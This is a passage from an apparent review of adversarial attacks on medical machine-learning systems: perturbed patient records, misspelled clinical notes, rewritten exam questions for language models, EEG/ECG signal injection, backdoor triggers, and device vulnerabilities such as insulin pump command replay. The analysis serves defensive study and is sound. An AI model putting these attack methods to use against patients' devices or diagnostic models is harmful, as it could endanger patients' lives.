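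The usual remedy is to divide each change by the range of its field. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) measures a change δ by the largest value of |δᵢ / Rᵢ|, where Rᵢ is the range of field i. This gives the fields a common scale, but the scale depends on which patients are in the data. If potassium runs from 2.5 to 6.5, a limit of 0.15 allows a change of 0.6. One mistyped value of 12.5 would increase the range from 4 to 10 and the allowed change to 1.5 for every patient.

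Clinical codes have no numeric range that could be used to scale a change. Software usually stores a category as a row of zeros with a single 1, and ordinary PGD can produce fractional values such as 0.4, which have no clinical meaning. Counting the changed fields (the L0 norm) avoids fractions, but it treats replacing a sprained ankle with a sprained wrist the same as replacing it with heart failure. *SurvAttack* (2024), an attack on models that predict survival, adds, removes or replaces codes. It ranks each edit by how much it changes the model's output and by how similar the codes are in a medical vocabulary. This is better than counting, but codes that are close in such a vocabulary can still call for different treatment, as do diabetes with kidney disease and diabetes without it.

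Missing values also carry information. Doctors tend to order a lactate test when they fear a patient is seriously ill, so the presence of a result is a clue whatever the number. Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, used a pattern of missing values as the trigger for a backdoor in a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. None of these measures can give a size for filling in a missing value, because there is no original number to subtract.

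### Rules as well as a size limit

A perturbation set for records therefore needs rules about which records are possible. Ben-Tov and colleagues write the attacker's task as finding a change δ such that

M(x + δ) ≠ y,  x + δ satisfies T,  Cost(δ) ≤ B

M is the model, x the original record, y its correct label, T the list of rules and B the attacker's budget. For a patient record, T needs at least these:

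- Each value stays within its permitted range and type, so a count is a whole number and a category is one entry from the list.
- Fields that the attacker cannot edit keep their values. These include anything that the hospital's software calculates after the attacker's last chance to intervene.
- Formulas still hold. Body mass index (BMI), for instance, is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres.
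- Events stay in a possible order. A patient can't leave hospital before arriving, and a blood test can't detect a drug before the first dose.

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) reviews studies of attacks on tabular data for three kinds of rule: which fields can change, which values are allowed and how fields relate to one another. In its count, 13 studies address all three. In 14 studies, researchers wrote the rules by hand from domain knowledge.

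An example shows why the size limit is not enough on its own. A man is 1.75 metres tall and weighs 98 kilograms, so his BMI is 98 / 1.75² = 32.0. Suppose an attacker wants a risk model to treat him as less obese, and that weight is scaled by a range of 120 kilograms, BMI by 30 and potassium by 4.

| | Original | BMI edited alone | Weight, BMI and potassium edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
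| Weight (kg) | 98 | 98 | 83 |
| BMI | 32.0 | 29.9 | 27.1 |
| Potassium (mmol/L) | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.9 |
| Fields changed | | 1 | 3 |
| Largest scaled change | | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Scaled L2 distance | | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| Possible record? | yes | no | yes |

Editing only the patient's BMI lowers it to 29.9, just under the usual obesity threshold of 30, but that value is impossible given his recorded height and weight. Editing three fields produces a plausible record of someone who has lost 15 kilograms since his last visit and whose potassium is still normal. The impossible record is the smaller change under all three norms, so a researcher who reduced ε to make the attack more realistic would exclude the plausible record first.

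Even if an altered record passes the rules, the model's new answer may be correct for that record, as with SCAR's forged heart attacks. A lower risk score, for example, might be right for a man who really had lost 15 kilograms.

### Early attacks on hospital records

Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, used a white-box attack to find out which measurements a hospital should double-check. Their data came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records from one Boston hospital. Each of the 37,559 records had 19 vital signs and laboratory values for each of 48 hours, or 912 entries per record. They attacked an LSTM, a neural network for sequences, that predicted whether the patient would die in hospital.

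The attack minimised the margin by which the model scored its original answer above the attacker's, plus λ times the sum of all the absolute changes. A larger λ makes more of the changes exactly zero. Sun and colleagues wanted few changes because an attack that adds both hypertension and heart failure to a record has in effect given the patient a new disease.

The attack changed 3% of the entries, or about 27, and none by more than 15% of its range. This switched the prediction to death for more than half of the patients the model had correctly predicted would survive. Switching a prediction from death to survival was harder.

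Sun and colleagues did not enforce strict constraints, and their variables include three that chemistry ties together. Blood pH depends on bicarbonate and on the pressure of carbon dioxide (PaCO₂):

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂) )

The Henderson–Hasselbalch equation gives a pH of 7.40 when bicarbonate is 24 and PaCO₂ is 40. If PaCO₂ rises to 50 and bicarbonate stays the same, the pH must fall to 7.30. In the attacks that changed the prediction from survival to death, PaCO₂ and bicarbonate ranked second and third of the 19 variables for susceptibility, while pH ranked twelfth. This suggests that many of the altered records didn't satisfy the equation. Some of the originals probably didn't either, since Sun and colleagues filled in missing values with each patient's average.

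*Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (2019) extended the idea to records that span a patient's successive visits. Its method, LAVA, aims to change as few features as possible. It picks them using the model's gradients and its attention weights, which indicate the parts of the history that the model relies on. The attack cut the models' area under the precision-recall curve from 0.5 to 0.08, where 1 would mean ranking every true case above every other patient. *MedAttacker* (2021) attacked three risk models without access to their gradients. Most of its comparison methods came from attacks on text, because a patient's list of codes can be treated much like a sentence.

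### Questionnaires and insurance claims

Liu (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems*, added an explicit set of medical rules. The system under attack asks a person up to eight questions, choosing each based on the earlier answers, and then predicts whether the person will die within four years. Liu trained it on 50 fields from a US household health survey with 182,630 responses. It was 89% accurate, but only 4.5% of the people died, so predicting survival for everyone would be about 95% accurate.

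Liu ran six white-box attacks on 1,000 correctly classified people, with seven perturbation budgets (ε) from 0.1 to 2.0. Averaged over these budgets, success ranged from 33% for FGSM to 65% for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. These averages are not very informative because the budgets differ so much. Each field runs from −1 to 1, so an L-infinity bound of 2.0 lets an attack change any answer to any other. At the smallest budget, which allows a change of 5% of each field's range, AutoAttack succeeded 36.5% of the time.

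The 247 rules cover permitted ranges, links between fields and consistency over time, and a program repairs records that break them. Some rules work well, such as the one that resets "pregnant" for a man, but others are too loose. In one of Liu's examples, the attack cut a 25-year-old's BMI from 35 to 18, and the program raised it to 22.5. The repaired record still implies that the person lost over a third of their body weight. A rule that checks only the final record cannot catch this, but a hospital that had weighed the person before would notice at once. Liu also accepts a change of age from 45 to 55 as "realistic aging or measurement uncertainty", although date of birth is perhaps the clearest example of a field that should stay fixed.

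Other rules are too strict. One raises the glucose of anyone with diabetes to at least 140 milligrams per decilitre, but people whose treatment is working often have lower readings. Liu also gives age-dependent limits for blood pressure, but neither glucose nor blood pressure is among the 50 fields in the experiment.

Liu reports a 97.6% success rate in generating clinically plausible examples, meaning that 41 of the 42 combinations of attack and ε passed an initial range check. This rate does not measure how many altered records a doctor would accept. Liu does not report how many answers each attack changed or how often the attacks succeed without the rules, so the effect of the rules is unknown.

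Insurance claims are an obvious target because billing fraud is profitable. Pang and Li (2025), in *An Attack Method for Medical Insurance Claim Fraud Detection*, report that their attack got fraudulent claims classified as legitimate 99% of the time. They trained a neural network to turn random noise into claims, using a loss that depends only on a substitute model's output and doesn't penalize impossible claims. The attack doesn't start from an original record, so there are no changed fields to count.

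The data also describe car insurance claims, not medical ones, despite the paper's title. The 1,000 records have fields such as "vehicle_claim" and "incident_severity". The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence about medical billing, where a claim has to fit a diagnosis, a procedure, a date and a patient's history.

### What happens to success rates under constraints

Rules only take options away from an attacker, so at a given budget they can't raise the success rate of the best possible attack. Measured success rates can still mislead, because researchers never run the best possible attack.

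Ben-Tov and colleagues dispute earlier researchers' conclusion that requiring records to obey rules makes models more robust. Those researchers had found that few adversarial examples survived once they enforced the rules. Under the same kind of rules, Ben-Tov and colleagues' attack produced records that obeyed the rules and fooled the model in up to 87.6% of cases, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. The low success rates in earlier work seem to have come largely from attacks that were poorly suited to tabular data.

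Their version of PGD scales each step to the range of the field, rounds whole-number fields and changes a category only by switching to another complete category. The full system then freezes the least useful fields one at a time to keep the number of edits low. Finally, a logic solver adjusts some of the fields until the record obeys every rule. The tests were all white-box and used data about phishing websites, bank customers and incomes, with 10 to 13 fields each, so the 87.6% can't be taken as a rate for hospital records.

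Ben-Tov and colleagues also extract the rules from the data automatically. Each rule specifies a combination of values that no pair of records may show. From patient records, the method could learn that of two people with the same height, the heavier never has the lower BMI, without being given the formula. Ben-Tov and colleagues judge a set of rules by its soundness (how many impossible records it rejects) and its completeness (how many real ones it accepts). They allow each rule to fail for up to 1% of cases because the data may contain errors. In a hospital, that 1% could include the sickest patients, so a learned rule may exclude combinations that are rare but possible.

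Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran an earlier test on medical data in *TabularBench*. They looked for public datasets with real records and known relationships between fields, and found five that met their criteria. One is a medical dataset of 91,713 intensive-care patients, with 186 fields and 31 rules relating them. Five types of neural network had accuracies of 72% to 80% on this dataset. Under an attack designed to respect the rules, their robust accuracy ranged from 5% to 61%. TabNet had the highest ordinary accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy. Training on adversarial examples raised the range of robust accuracy to 45% to 67%, though one network got worse.

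Simonetto and colleagues count an attack as failed if it produces an impossible record. Attacks that ignore the rules for valid records often do this, which makes the model look safer than it is. For networks with ordinary training, results from these attacks did not predict results from attacks that follow the rules, so a hospital could not use the easier test, which ignores the rules, to choose between models.

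That scoring assumes that something rejects impossible records before the model sees them. TabularBench describes a monitoring system that quarantines them. Where a hospital has no such check, the man's altered record, with its BMI of 29.9, reaches the model, and success rates measured under constraints understate the danger. Recalculating the BMI from height and weight would catch that edit and takes very little computation.

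### Clinical text

A natural measure of distance is even harder to define for text than for codes, since one word such as "no" can reverse a diagnosis. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment* (2020) used misspellings, which a reader would attribute to hurried typing. In one note, changes such as "conronary atery" for "coronary artery" cut the number of correct billing codes among the model's top five from five to one.

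Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, instead grade attacks by how likely the situation is in practice. They tested 16 language models from 2024 and 2025, since superseded, on questions from the medical exam dataset MedQA. Software agents rewrote questions that a model had answered correctly, for up to five rounds, and 94% of those answers eventually became wrong.

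Three of the six kinds of rewriting have a low plausibility grade: replacing the correct option with "none of the options are correct", asking which treatment is *not* best, and adding more wrong options. Asking which treatment is not best was the most effective single method, with a 60% success rate, but it resembles a logic puzzle more than anything a patient would type. Adding irrelevant details has a medium grade. Misleading hints, such as a colleague's wrong opinion, and impossible values, such as a creatinine of 420 instead of 4.2, have a high grade.

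The last of these reverses the convention in TabularBench by treating an impossible value as a realistic typing error, which the model must point out to pass. Doctors checked samples of the rewritten exam questions and judged 97% of those with impossible values to be valid, compared with 86% of those with extra options.

Pan and colleagues' second test is more relevant to practice because it left out the three low-grade methods. They rewrote 192 open-ended health questions, for which doctors had written scoring criteria, to make a model fail a criterion it had previously met. This worked 76% of the time on average against the six best models. The attacking software had an advantage over typing errors and confused patients because it could target a known criterion.

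## Whether a computed perturbation can be delivered through the sensor

An attacker can change a laboratory value or a nurse's note by typing new text. A heart trace is harder to change because it starts as a voltage on the skin. Most of the ECG and EEG attacks described so far skipped this stage by altering stored recordings. Premise 2 is that an attacker could make the same changes to a live signal. Unless they have the network access to rewrite the data on its way to the model, they have to introduce the change as a real signal at the sensor or its wiring.

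Delivering a computed perturbation through the sensor requires what security researchers call signal injection. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) points out that cryptography can protect a message between two chips, but nothing comparable can authenticate the voltage that reaches the digitiser. The paper also distinguishes attacks that only disrupt a reading from attacks that make the device record a waveform the attacker chose. A computed perturbation needs the second kind, which is more difficult. When the survey was written in 2019, the only publicly known signal injection attacks were laboratory demonstrations.

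### What a live signal demands

Chen and colleagues, whose attack on stored ECGs fooled a network but not three cardiologists, also planned an attack on live ones. Wu and colleagues list similar difficulties for EEG. Between them, and with one difficulty that applies to software that reads single heartbeats, an attacker faces these obstacles:

- The signal has not happened yet. PGD needs the complete recording, and once a 30-second trace is complete it is too late to add anything at the electrodes.
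- The attacker doesn't know exactly when the recording, the heartbeat or the stimulus will start.
- Filters remove some of the frequencies that the perturbation may rely on.
- Beat-detection software can mistake an added bump for a heartbeat and then cut the trace in the wrong places.
- Each channel needs its own change. A perturbation for a 32-electrode EEG consists of 32 different signals, but one source of interference reaches many electrodes at once.

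A small timing error can remove most of a perturbation's effect. In the earlier linear model of a heart trace, a perturbation aligned with the weights moved the score by 1.5, and a random one moved it by about 0.03. If neighbouring weights are unrelated, an aligned perturbation that arrives one sample (3.3 milliseconds) late has no more effect than a random one. Real networks respond to smoother features and should tolerate more delay, especially in slow perturbations. A delay of 12.5 milliseconds turns a 40-hertz ripple upside down but hardly changes a 1-hertz wave.

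### One perturbation for many beats and arrival times

Attackers can handle the first obstacle with a universal perturbation, a fixed change like SCAR's that they compute in advance from old recordings and add to new ones as they happen. For the timing, they can use expectation over transformation, a method from research on physical objects that fool cameras from any angle. They test the perturbation under many random conditions while searching for it and keep what works on average.

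Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, combine both ideas. Their search looks for the short signal b that maximises

E[ log P(yₜ | x + T(b, s)) ] − λ Σ_f |M(f) · F(f, b)|

x is a heartbeat from the training data, yₜ the label that the attacker wants and P the probability that the network gives to that label. T(b, s) moves the perturbation by a random shift s, and E is the average over all the heartbeats and shifts. In the second term, F(f, b) is the strength of the perturbation at frequency f. M(f) is 1 for frequencies that the device filters out and 0 for the rest, so the search pays a penalty, weighted by λ, for anything the filter would remove.

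Suppose a perturbation could arrive at any of ten moments. Candidate A gives the attacker's label a probability of 0.99 at one moment and 0.05 at the other nine, so its average log probability is about −2.70. Candidate B gives 0.60 at all ten, for an average of about −0.51. A search that maximizes this average selects B, although A is far better if it arrives at that one moment.

A perturbation that has to work on many beats at many moments can't exploit the details of any one beat, so it usually has to be larger. Chen and colleagues accounted for this in their attack on live signals by setting a minimum size for the perturbation as well as a maximum.

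### The EEG attacks, from an assumed module to the scalp

The first attacks on EEG classifiers assumed an attacker who faced none of these obstacles. In *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, Zhang and Wu (2019) assumed that their jamming module could receive each complete recording and alter it just before it reached the classifier. One of their tests used recordings of people watching six images flash on a screen. The network had to detect whether each flash showed the image the person was looking for, based on the P300, a brain response that occurs about 300 milliseconds after a rare stimulus.

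Zhang and Wu used full knowledge of EEGNet, a small network for EEG, to cut its accuracy on this task from 82% to 19%. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 82%, so a signal delivered with the right strength but the wrong shape may do nothing. If the original recordings were in microvolts, the attack changed each sample by 1 microvolt, and an attacker at the electrodes would need extremely fine control.

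Zhang, Wu and others then attacked spellers, which let people who cannot move or speak pick letters by looking at them. In a P300 speller, the rows and columns of a grid of letters flash in turn, and the software looks for the row and column that produce the strongest brain response. According to Wu and colleagues, the attack used a template computed only from training data and could change a "Y" into an "N". The attacker no longer had to see the signal first, but still needed a separate perturbation for each channel and the exact start time of each trial.

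Liu, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*, computed universal perturbations for three networks. They minimised the average loss over a set of training recordings:

min over v of E[ l(x + v, y) ] + α · C(x, v), with no value of v larger than ξ

v is the perturbation, and l is a loss that is lowest when the attack works. C is an optional penalty, for example on the perturbation's total size, with weight α, and ξ plays the part of ε. EEGNet's accuracy on the flashing images fell from 81% to 17%. One flash in six showed the target, so 17% is what a network scores if it reports a target every time. In tests on people whose recordings the network had not seen in training, targeted attacks produced the chosen label in 83% to 100% of trials.

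Liu and colleagues also tried perturbations that would be easier to deliver. They made shorter ones for fewer channels, trained them at random positions and tested each at 30 random positions per trial. These still worked, but less well the shorter they were or the fewer channels they covered. Sending the same signal to every channel was much less effective. On the flashing images, it left EEGNet with an accuracy of 47%, compared with 17% when each channel got a different signal. On a task where people imagined moving a hand, their feet or their tongue, it left another network's accuracy unchanged at 74%, while different signals for each channel cut it to 25%.

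Two later attacks in the review by Wu and colleagues avoid all four obstacles it lists. Bian and colleagues attacked spellers in which each letter flickers at its own rate and the software detects that rate in the EEG. Adding a signal at another letter's rate changed the output to that letter almost every time, regardless of when the signal began. Like SCAR's forged heart attacks, this signal is what the software is designed to detect, so the attack does not depend on an odd weakness in a neural network. Meng and colleagues used a backdoor with a trigger that someone could insert while the EEG is being recorded, but it works only if the attacker has also poisoned the training data.

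| Attack | Can be fixed before the signal starts | Needs no separate signal for each channel | Needs no exact start time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Wu | no | no | no |
| Zhang, Wu and others, on spellers | yes | no | no |
| Liu and colleagues | yes | partly | partly |
| Bian and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |
| Meng and colleagues (backdoor) | yes | yes | yes |

Even a perturbation that passes all three columns may be physically impossible to produce on a head. The scalp conducts electricity, so a voltage applied at one point spreads to neighbouring electrodes, which prevents an attacker from setting each channel independently. *Physically-Constrained Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Machine Interfaces* models this spread, limits the attack to perturbations consistent with it, and reports a success rate of more than 50% against EEGNet. This test is stricter than one that lets the attacker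 choose each channel's signal freely, but it still doesn't model the equipment needed to produce the voltage.

### The ECG attacks, from simulation to a wired volunteer

Chen and colleagues computed each of their perturbations for live ECGs from a single recording and tested it on 100 others with the same original label. For each test recording, they shifted the perturbation at random 200 times and filtered it before adding it to the signal. The average success rate was between 97% and 100% for every pair of original and target labels. A shorter perturbation would reduce the time an attacker has to spend near the patient, but the success rate fell in most cases as they shortened it from 30 seconds towards 5.

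These rates are for idealised delivery. Chen and colleagues had no equipment for a physical test, so they added the perturbation digitally, without distortion. Their filters removed only drift below 0.05 hertz and mains hum, while KardiaMobile, the device that made the recordings, keeps only frequencies from 0.5 to 40 hertz. The simulated attack could therefore have used frequencies that the real device would have blocked. The three cardiologists noticed nothing that changed their diagnosis, but they saw only the attack on stored files, so their judgement doesn't cover the simulated attack, which has a minimum size.

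Ono and colleagues went on to build the hardware. They targeted a network that labels individual heartbeats and computed two perturbations, each shorter than a beat. One was meant to make any beat look like an S beat, which starts too early in the upper part of the heart. The other was meant to imitate a V beat, which starts too early in the lower chambers. In simulation, the first succeeded up to 65.4% of the time and the second up to 56.2%.

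The perturbations were clearly visible. The network receives each beat scaled from 0 to 1, and the two perturbations reached 0.19 and 0.40 on that scale. For a beat that spans 1 millivolt, that would be 190 and 400 microvolts, or 19 and 40 times the bound that Han and colleagues appear to have used. Ono and colleagues limited the height mainly to keep the beat detector from counting extra heartbeats. They accept that a specialist who saw the trace would probably become suspicious.

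For the physical test, Ono and colleagues recorded a healthy volunteer for two minutes at a time and fed the perturbation into the ECG circuit through a wire. The equipment first measured the volunteer's heartbeat, then timed and scaled the perturbation to match it. They also had complete knowledge of the network. Even with these advantages, 40 injections per recording produced an average of only about five extra S beats (12%) or three extra V beats (8%), over ten recordings of each kind.

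The network made more mistakes than that without any attack. It mislabelled about 7.8% of the volunteer's normal beats, or roughly 12 in each two-minute recording, mainly as S beats. The three extra V beats are therefore the clearer sign that the injection had an effect.

It is not clear why so much of the effect disappeared. Ono and colleagues suggest electrical noise, errors in stretching the perturbation to fit each beat, and perturbations that landed on a tall peak. The volunteer's heartbeat may also have differed from those in the training data. Adding the same perturbation digitally to the volunteer's clean recording would separate these causes. If it also failed there, the hardware would not be the cause.

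Ono and colleagues also did not compare their perturbations with an arbitrary bump of the same height. Zhang and Wu used random noise for this kind of comparison in EEG. Ono and colleagues recorded the volunteer only with and without their perturbations, so it is unclear how many of the three to five extra beats came from the computed shape and how many any disturbance that large would have caused. They conclude that the attack would need an insider with access to both the device and the network.

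An attacker who supplies the entire signal avoids most of these problems. Wu and colleagues describe attacks on systems that identify people by their heartbeat, in which the attacker alters their own ECG to resemble the victim's and presents it to the sensor. The attacker doesn't have to time the change to a live heartbeat, because there is none underneath. Researchers have proposed a similar attack on identification by PPG. Both attacks produce a false recording rather than a small change to a patient's real one.

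### Radio interference

Wires and electrode leads can act as antennas, which lets an attacker inject a signal without touching the device. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) tested this on three implantable defibrillators and a pacemaker. A pacemaker sends a small pulse when it senses no heartbeat, so a false heartbeat can make it withhold a pulse the patient needs. A defibrillator gives a strong shock when it senses a dangerous rhythm, so a false rhythm can trigger one.

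In open air, interference stopped the pacing of all four devices, at median maximum distances of 0.68 to 1.57 metres. One defibrillator also gave an unnecessary shock at up to 1.67 metres, while the other two gave none. A body surrounds an implant with salty, conducting fluid, so Foo Kune and colleagues repeated the pacing test in saline, with these results:

| Set-up | Devices tested | Greatest distance at which pacing stopped |
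|---|---|---|
| Open air | 4 | 0.68 to 1.57 m |
| Only the tips of the leads in saline | 2 | 3 to 5 cm |
| Device and leads fully in saline | 4 | pacing never stopped |
| Synthetic human body | 1 | 8 cm |

The often-quoted distance of 5 centimetres comes from the set-up with only the lead tips in saline. With everything submerged, the interference still appeared in the device's readings but was too weak to stop the pacing. The synthetic body is the most realistic of the four set-ups, but Foo Kune and colleagues ran only two trials with it. A stronger transmitter could reach further, so none of these distances is a fixed safety limit.

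Foo Kune and colleagues connected an external ECG machine to a simulator of a patient in ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and pumps no blood. They left two leads unplugged within 5 centimetres of the transmitter, and the machine reported a pulse of 66 beats a minute. Loose leads so close to the transmitter favour the attacker, so this test provides little evidence about how the attack would work on a properly connected patient.

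None of these devices used a neural network, and the false signals were large because the attacker in *Ghost Talk* wants to drown out the real signal. The study is good evidence that radio interference can get through a medical sensor and its filters, but it did not try to add a few microvolts of a particular shape to a heartbeat that remains visible.

It also proposes a way for a pacemaker to check whether a signal it senses is real. After a pulse, heart tissue cannot respond to another for a short time. If the device sends a pulse and then senses a response that living tissue could not have produced, the response must be false. A watch or an external monitor can't use this check because neither stimulates the heart.

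In *A First Look at the Security of EEG-based Systems and Intelligent Algorithms*, Hossen, Tu and Hei (2023) put EEG electrodes on a watermelon, which conducts at its surface much as a scalp does, and injected interference from about 1 metre away. They rescaled the recorded interference to a range comparable with a public set of EEG recordings and added it to those recordings on a computer. They used no knowledge of the models they were attacking.

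The most damaging kind of interference cut a neural network's accuracy at detecting seizures from 99% to 20%. Seizures made up 20% of the recordings, so the network was classifying every recording as a seizure. A decision tree, a simpler type of model, was still 62% accurate under the same interference. Other kinds of interference of comparable strength left the network at 99%, so strength alone didn't cause the drop. The most damaging kind overlapped with normal brain rhythms, so a filter that removed it would also remove part of the EEG.

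Hossen and colleagues showed that interference can reach EEG electrodes from a metre away and that signals of this kind can cause errors in a seizure detector, but they did not show both in one working system. Because of the rescaling, they did not test whether interference would arrive at a harmful strength, and a melon, unlike a patient, has no brain activity and doesn't blink or move. They also did not show that an attacker could hide a seizure, although they warn of this in their introduction. Most of the errors were false alarms, and they leave attacks that produce a chosen error to future work.

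They also found that the circuit distorted what they sent, adding extra frequencies to even a simple test signal. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen trace this kind of distortion to amplifiers and protective parts in the digitiser whose output is not exactly proportional to their input. Crude interference can still do damage after such distortion, but a perturbation that depends on thousands of small, coordinated changes is more vulnerable to it. Its designer would have to measure the distortion on a similar device and include it in the search, as Ono and colleagues did with filters.

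How much each obstacle matters depends on the sensor. A glucose monitor that reports every five minutes gives an attacker time to see one reading and plan a change to the next, so millisecond delays don't matter. Hossen and colleagues mention earlier injection studies on blood glucose in artificial pancreases and skin temperature in infant incubators, but none tested a machine-learning model. PPG measures light and has no long electrode leads to pick up interference, so distances measured on pacemaker leads and EEG electrodes are a poor guide to it.

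### Changing what the person sees

An attacker can also leave the sensor alone and change the brain activity it records. In *Adversarial Stimuli*, Upadhayay and Behzadan (2022) asked seven people to play the video game Pong with an EEG headset, moving the paddle up by imagining a throw and down by imagining a kick. When the ball and paddle flickered at random intervals, the average score fell from 17.1 to 8, and all seven players did worse. All seven also scored lower when the display flickered in an easier warm-up with a stationary ball.

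This method avoids the problems of filtering and of matching each channel because the altered signal comes from the person's own brain. The attacker must control the display or perhaps the lighting. But Upadhayay and Behzadan did not compute the flicker to exploit a weakness in the model, and they could not choose which wrong movement it would cause.

The flicker may simply have distracted the players. Upadhayay and Behzadan doubt this because one EEG measure of attention went up, but that evidence is indirect and comes from seven people. A better test would be to have the same people play with an ordinary joystick and the same flicker. If their scores dropped as much with the joystick, the flicker would have disrupted the players rather than the brain-computer interface.

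## What an attacker can reach in a medical device

An attacker can also change a recording after the signal leaves the electrodes. The signal may pass through a radio link, a phone, a hospital network and a company's servers before it is used for a diagnosis, and different people have access to it at each point. Premise 3 assumes that an attacker can reach the input and also knows the model or can imitate it, but few people can do both. A nurse can touch a patient's electrodes but has probably never seen the model's parameters, while the engineer who trained the model may have no way to alter any patient's recording.

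### Where someone could alter the signal

*Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (Bagley, Rose and colleagues, 2026) surveys the routes an attacker could take into a brain-computer interface, from chip factories to cloud servers. Most of these routes also apply to other connected medical devices. The table follows the signal outwards from the patient and ends with two places where an attacker would act before the recording starts.

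| Access point | Who has access | Could they alter a waveform in time? | What else they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes and leads | Patient, carers, staff, someone nearby with a transmitter | Yes, but they must act before they have seen the whole trace | Unplug a lead, record a different person |
| Wireless link | Anyone in radio range, if the device doesn't check who is sending | Only if they can replace the data as it passes | Send commands, block readings |
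| Phone or gateway | Owner, family, app maker, malicious software | Yes, if the phone holds the recording before the model reads it | Change the displayed result, silence an alert |
| Hospital network | Staff, contractors, intruders | Yes, if the model reads recordings that travel or sit unprotected | Take over monitors, lock records for ransom |
| Cloud service | Provider's staff, anyone with a stolen login | Yes, the recording is usually complete | Change the diagnosis itself, copy records |
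| Training data | Technicians, record-keepers, analysts, partner hospitals | No | Plant errors in the next version of the model |
| Supply chain | Chip makers, firmware suppliers, shippers | Yes, through altered firmware | Replace the model, disable alarms, swap the device |

Where the model runs determines which of these places matter for an adversarial example. If a watch detects atrial fibrillation on the wrist, an intruder in the hospital network can falsify the report the doctor reads but can't change the watch's detection result. If the watch sends the raw trace to a server for analysis, an intruder anywhere between the two can alter the model's input.

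The attacker's location also determines how much time they have. Malicious software on a phone can wait for a complete 30-second trace, run PGD on it and pass on the altered file a few seconds later, while the user is still expecting to wait for a result. An attacker at the electrodes can't do this. The attack by Han and colleagues on stored ECG files is therefore fairly realistic for a compromised phone or server, even though it ignores every physical obstacle at the skin. It is a poor model of an attack on an implanted defibrillator, which allows no such delay.

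An attacker with physical access has other options, including fault injection, which Bagley and colleagues describe. The attacker disturbs a device's power supply or clock, or aims an electromagnetic pulse at it, so that it skips an instruction or a security check. This typically works from centimetres to about a metre away. It can make a device malfunction, but it is far too imprecise to produce a chosen waveform. Someone who handles the device in a warehouse can do more, such as load different firmware (the software built into the hardware) or replace the unit with a counterfeit. Manufacturers can make such tampering harder by giving each unit a signed digital identity and building devices that refuse unsigned firmware.

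### Access found in products on sale

Security notices show which of these openings have existed in devices patients were using. In June 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a stranger near the patient could connect wirelessly to certain Medtronic insulin pumps and make them deliver too much insulin or none (*Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks*, 2019). Medtronic could not fix the affected models with an update, so it offered replacements. The American Hospital Association (2019) put the number of US patients with these pumps at about 4,000.

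Healthcare Purchasing News' *Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps have Class I recall for cybersecurity risks* (November 2019) reported that someone could record the wireless commands from a pump's remote control and play them back. The attacker wouldn't need to understand the format of the commands, let alone any model. FDA put the recall in its most serious class. In 2022, it issued another alert, reposted by Guthrie County Hospital, about the MiniMed 600 series. This vulnerability was more limited, since a nearby person might gain access only while the pump was pairing with another component.

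An intruder could attack the patient monitors in FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) from much further away. These monitors display heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. The US cybersecurity agency CISA analysed three versions of their firmware. Its report, *Contec CMS8000 Contains a Backdoor*, describes a hidden function in all three, along with another that leaked patient data. FDA warned that an intruder could crash a monitor or take it over and corrupt its data, and could do this to every affected monitor on a network at once. It told hospitals to check that the displayed readings matched the patient's actual condition. Contec's July 2025 patch removes networking altogether, so staff can read the vital signs only at the bedside.

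Security notices about medical products have continued to appear. Yesil Science's *FDA Recalls IntelePACS Software Over Cyber Risk* (2026) reported in November that a critical flaw in widely used imaging software put patients' diagnostic records at risk. In December, CyberSec24's *CEFALY Replacing Connected Devices Over Security Flaw* (2026) covered a CISA advisory on CEFALY Connected, a nerve stimulator for migraine. Every version of the device contains hard-coded credentials, login details built into the product. An attacker with these credentials could take over an active connection or impersonate a legitimate device. The company is replacing the devices.

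None of the intruders in these notices would need to know anything about a machine-learning model. The Contec monitors come closest to what an evasion attack requires, because someone who can corrupt a monitor's data could in principle feed an altered trace to any software that reads it. With the 2019 pumps, the intruder controls the dose directly, whatever a glucose model would have recommended. FDA knew of no harm to patients from the pumps or the monitors when it published the two notices. The notices cover only products that somebody examined, so they don't show how common such flaws are.

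### Who could know the model

White-box access is most plausible for wearables, because anyone can buy one. If the watch or its app contains the model, the buyer can study it, and what they learn applies to every other device with the same parameters. Manufacturers can encrypt the model, but the device has to hold the key. Bagley and colleagues note that someone with brief physical access can sometimes read out stored keys without leaving obvious marks. They also cite researchers who recovered keys from several metres away using consumer-grade radio equipment, which picked up faint emissions that vary with a chip's calculations.

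Bedside monitors are harder to buy than watches, but CISA's analysis of the Contec firmware shows that outsiders can obtain and take apart a monitor's software. If those firmware packages had contained an unencrypted model, the analysts would have had it too.

Implants are the hardest devices for an attacker to obtain, and those that Foo Kune and colleagues tested with radio interference had no neural network. To attack a device that follows simple rules, an attacker needs to know its thresholds. White-box methods from image research are of little use here because they rely on gradients.

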